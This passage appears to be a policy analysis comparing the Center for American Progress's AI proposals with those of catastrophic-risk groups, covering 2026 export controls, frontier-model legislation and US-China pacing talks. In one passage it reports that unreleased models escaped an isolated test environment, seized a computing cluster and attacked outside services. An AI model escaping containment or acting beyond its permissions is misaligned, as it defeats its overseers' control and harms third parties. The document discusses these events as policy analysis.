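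The government's best argument is based on what the models can produce. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" partly for this reason, but he wrote before the letter was public. In the letter, Commerce restricted the models themselves, not particular kinds of answers. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on June 23.

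The restriction looked less like an isolated case after June 26, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic restored access the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the deadline for the voluntary framework passed on August 1 without public confirmation that the framework existed. A group of senators wrote to the administration two days later. The administration then reportedly finished the framework but kept it secret.

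### CAP's response

Conner published CAP's position on August 6 in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He used the term "de facto licensing" to mean that the government was controlling which models companies could release, even though no statute had created a license. He thought the export controls worked as a threat, and that OpenAI had accepted the government's "voluntary" request with Anthropic's experience in mind.

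OpenAI's statements are good evidence that the government influenced the launch, but they don't show that the company acted out of fear, since it might have cooperated anyway. Still, the label seems largely fair, because government action had led two leading developers to limit access to new models within two weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from outside the left, describes Trump's order in nearly the same terms as progressive critics do.

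Conner accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wrote that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. He objected to a president doing this in secret and without checks, particularly one whose administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. He warned that under a secret system, a president could give early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which he had invested.

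He asked Congress to hold hearings and write a framework for frontier models, meaning those at least as capable as the best models of the day. The framework might give the president temporary power to restrict a model, including one whose weights anyone can download. Any restriction would require disclosure and allow judicial review, and Congress might be able to override it.

Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Loper Bright helps a company less against the Commerce Department than against, say, a housing regulator.

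A congressional override would be harder to arrange. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a new law, which the president can veto. Overriding a president's own restriction would therefore usually take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It would be more effective to make each restriction expire after a fixed period unless Congress voted to extend it.

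The biggest gap in Conner's proposal is that he doesn't say how dangerous a model must be before the government can restrict it, or who should judge. Without a standard, a court would have little to review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* is more specific about the order of work, saying that Commerce should publish its criteria first and Congress should then put them into law. Conner was still raising questions about the framework in an October article for Lawfare.

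CAP's acceptance of emergency action is consistent with its 2024 advice. Shaw and colleagues had suggested that the National Security Council define AI emergencies in advance and that the White House seek a published legal opinion on its powers. The Commerce Department's secret letter followed neither suggestion, so Conner could object to it without abandoning CAP's earlier position.

But the call for strong checks is a real change in emphasis. In 2024, CAP was mainly looking for powers a president could use, and was willing to explore the idea that foreign-made chips might bring an American model under emergency economic law. Commerce's broad reading of "export" is similar improvisation, though it probably has a better legal basis. Any president could also have used CAP's theory, including one CAP distrusted. Conner did not revisit that theory in August, but his call for disclosure and court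 review "regardless of the authority used" would cover it.

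## How does CAP's agenda compare with those of groups focused on catastrophic risk?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signers, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily.

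CAP rejected the idea of a pause a month later, in the same report that asked Biden for an executive order. Conner wrote that competition between companies made a pause unlikely, that a pause "would not fully address the range of current and future harms," and that it needed an accompanying plan of action. He proposed using the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as that plan.

He was right that the labs would not pause. His complaint about the missing plan was less fair, because the signers had also asked for a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits and liability for harm. The Blueprint mostly concerns systems that affect people's rights and opportunities, so it gives little guidance on controlling a model that its developers don't understand.

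Conner took catastrophic risk seriously. He wanted the National Security Council and the White House science office to recommend ways to reduce "potentially existential threats," such as "runaway artificial general intelligence." He noted that two presidents had struggled to act against TikTok, a foreign-owned app, and thought a president might have similar trouble with a dangerous American AI system. He therefore proposed that officials list the powers the president already had and tell Congress which new ones the president might need.

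The hardware study Conner requested from the Commerce Department was also ambitious, since it could cover security features built into chips and even licenses for chips and large computing clusters. But these requests took up only a few paragraphs of a report that was mostly about rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

### Regulating uses and regulating models

Most groups focused on catastrophic risk want to regulate the model itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for this. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that its abilities can spread quickly to other people. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and a regulator with the power to enforce the standards, possibly through licenses.

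The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, examined how much oversight of frontier AI the government could carry out without Congress. Its 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, defines full oversight as tracking and licensing both advanced chips and the creation of frontier models, and licensing the models' release. LawAI concluded that existing law is not enough and expected full oversight to need substantial new legislation, but it ranked the existing powers that might help in the meantime.

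LawAI and CAP chose several of the same laws, including the Defense Production Act, the emergency economic powers act and the 1949 purchasing law, but often for different purposes. CAP wanted to use the purchasing law to protect contractors' employees from software that manages them. LawAI suggested using it to add a contract clause that would stop a company from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until the model had passed a safety review. Contractors might also be barred from doing business with companies that ignored this requirement.

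LawAI thought even this wider version would probably survive in court. That seems optimistic, given that three appeals courts had blocked Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors. A safety condition on the AI the government itself buys would be much easier to defend.

LawAI anticipated the events of 2026 better than CAP did. It pointed to the "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department had used for Nvidia's chips in 2022 and would use against Anthropic two years after the memorandum. LawAI also warned that restrictions on publishing a model could violate the First Amendment, since courts had struck down similar rules on encryption software in the 1990s.

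By 2026, the debate had moved on to what legislation Congress should write. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), set out the group's minimum conditions for a federal law. Developers would have to test frontier models before releasing them and add safeguards against any dangerous capabilities. The government would set the standards, verify that companies met them, and follow a defined procedure to restrict or pause a model that posed substantial risks.

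FLI went further in October 2025, when it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such a system could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it.

| Agenda | Main harm | What it regulates | What triggers a duty | Institution in charge | Legal basis |
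|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, 2023–24 | Discrimination, privacy abuse, job loss | Mainly uses of AI | Mostly a decision about a person, or management of a worker | Existing agencies, with White House coordination | Existing law first, then new statutes |
| CAP, August–September 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattacks, abuse of government power over models | Frontier models | A security threat still to be defined | The president, with checks by Congress and courts; US-China talks | New statute and diplomacy |
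| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Severe risks to public safety | Frontier models and their developers | Potentially dangerous capabilities | A regulator with enforcement powers | New law, possibly with licenses |
| LawAI, 2024 | Threats to national security | Chips, model creation and release | Varies with the law used | Mainly the Commerce Department | Existing law as a stopgap, then new legislation |
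| FLI, 2025 | Loss of control and other extreme harms | Development of superintelligence | An attempt to build it | Not specified | A ban, with no legal text |
| ARI, 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Frontier models and their developers | Planned release, then dangerous capabilities | One or more federal agencies | New federal statute |

The biggest practical difference is in what triggers regulation. A program that rejects tenants over old eviction notices can do serious harm with far less capability than a frontier model, so a rule triggered by capability would miss it. A rule triggered by decisions about tenants might not cover a frontier model that can help someone build a weapon. A government could easily have both kinds of rule, so the two camps disagree mainly about priorities.

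### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) thought the 2023 pause letter was harmful. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* argued that the signers emphasized hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm that AI companies were already doing, including worker exploitation and large-scale data theft. Lawmakers who share the signers' view of the risks might spend their limited time on superintelligence instead of biased lending software.

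Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

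The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more overall. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about catastrophe leaves less for immediate harms.

The experiments can't show how lawmakers are affected. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings and an agency has only so many lawyers. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing from lobbyists for months. Frightening stories could still change what Congress works on even if the public's concerns stay the same.

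People focused on catastrophic risk worry that rules for particular uses start too late, because some dangers arise before anyone outside the lab uses a model. This argument became much stronger in July 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

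CAP's proposed rules for lenders, landlords and contractors would not have prevented this, since none of them was using the models. A test before public release could also have come too late. ARI's proposal partly addresses the problem by requiring audits of a lab's general safety practices, but a law written for this kind of incident would also need to cover models that companies use only internally.

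### CAP's case for pacing

CAP addressed the problem directly in September 2026, shortly before US and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* calls for talks on "pacing," or deliberately moderating the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Conner wrote it with two of CAP's foreign policy experts, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz.

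CAP relies heavily on the July incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites, and both paused training on new models before largely restarting with stronger safeguards. CAP also points to AI's growing role in building its own successors, which could speed up development beyond effective human oversight.

CAP also cites as evidence an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi emphasized that the signers wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

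The letter is good evidence that many people close to the technology are worried and don't think their employers can solve the problem alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a lab that slows down by itself risks falling behind. But the signers did not say how pacing would work, and Fortune (2026) called their language "slightly vague."

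IFP offers a more concrete version, in which the government would first identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to practical uses of existing AI. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

CAP proposed five goals for the US-China talks:

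1. Set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. Agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as opposed to commercial competition.
3. Create a working group on pacing and announce its next meeting.
4. Declare that both countries should publish their latest research on AI alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and control.
5. Have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement on loss of control and on talks about pacing.

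The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television that many people read as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks. The broadcaster also demanded that the United States first prove its rules worked on its own companies, by publishing the rules and requiring outside audits. CAP says this is "mostly already achieved." That is too generous, because the administration's framework for frontier models was still secret and the Illinois audits that CAP cites do not begin until 2028.

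The proposal on research is more persuasive. CAP argues that the United States could benefit from publishing safety research even if China published none, because Chinese developers might use it to make their open models safer. But some safety research also makes models more useful. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as alignment research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. The two governments would need to decide which results were safe to share.

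### Bessent's objection

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the US side, had already dismissed a pause on September 8, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Conner had made a similar point about companies in 2023, writing that business incentives made FLI's pause unlikely.

CAP replies that Bessent was assuming China would refuse to cooperate, and that the way to find out was to ask. CAP also thinks the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing may see a rushed American model as the most likely source. This guess about China's interests is reasonable, but CAP offers little direct evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Xi had said publicly that AI should always remain under human control, which is consistent with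 CAP's theory but commits him to very little.

CAP's answer is a good argument for talks but a weaker one for a slowdown, because each country would still have a reason to cheat. CAP mentions critics who say nobody could monitor or enforce a deal, but it doesn't explain how either government would check what the other's labs were doing. IFP takes this problem more seriously and recommends a program to develop verification technology, including a data center whose activity outsiders could fully verify.

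In 2024, LawAI pointed out that the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects those companies from antitrust suits. It suggested that AI developers could use such an agreement to set a common pace for larger training runs. This would fit CAP's original method of using existing law, but CAP's September report names no domestic law that could support pacing.

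### What the talks produced

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on September 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits." Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the governments to use the channel (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

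According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), by November 10 Bessent was saying the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight. This was closer to CAP's agenda than his September remarks. But a week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

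Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same trip, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

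Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement could reduce the danger of AI starting a war, but it would not slow the development of frontier models.

| CAP's goal | Publicly announced by late November 2026 |
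|---|---|
| Red phone | A channel for AI incidents, with its triggers and staffing unclear |
| Definition of a genuine security threat | No agreed definition |
| Working group on pacing | A general AI dialogue, with no announced commitment to discuss pacing |
| Publication of safety research | No announced commitment |
| Joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | General support for guardrails, with no announced joint statement on pacing |

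CAP therefore got most of its first goal and part of its third. Its influence on either is doubtful, because the administration was already working on an incident channel.

### Where CAP and the safety groups still differ

CAP now agrees with ARI that loss of control is a serious risk, that Congress should pass a frontier AI law, and that presidents shouldn't be able to restrict models under secret or arbitrary rules. ARI also describes the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as "de facto" licensing. CAP and ARI both want states to keep most of their power over AI. ARI would let a strong federal law replace state rules in narrow areas such as testing models for catastrophic risk, while CAP has generally preferred a federal floor that states can exceed.

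ARI is more specific than CAP about developers' obligations. It wants mandatory testing, standards set by the government and independent checks on every frontier developer. CAP's August proposal focuses more on controlling the government's power to restrict a model. Neither group gives an exact danger threshold, but ARI's plan would require a federal agency to set standards.

CAP differs more from FLI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. CAP wants governments to have the option of slowing down if human control begins to fail. This approach is easier for companies and governments to accept, but it depends on them recognizing the danger early enough to use that option.

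CAP has also kept its older agenda. In the same month as the pacing report, it asked the FTC to act on surveillance pricing, which ARI's frontier framework does not address.
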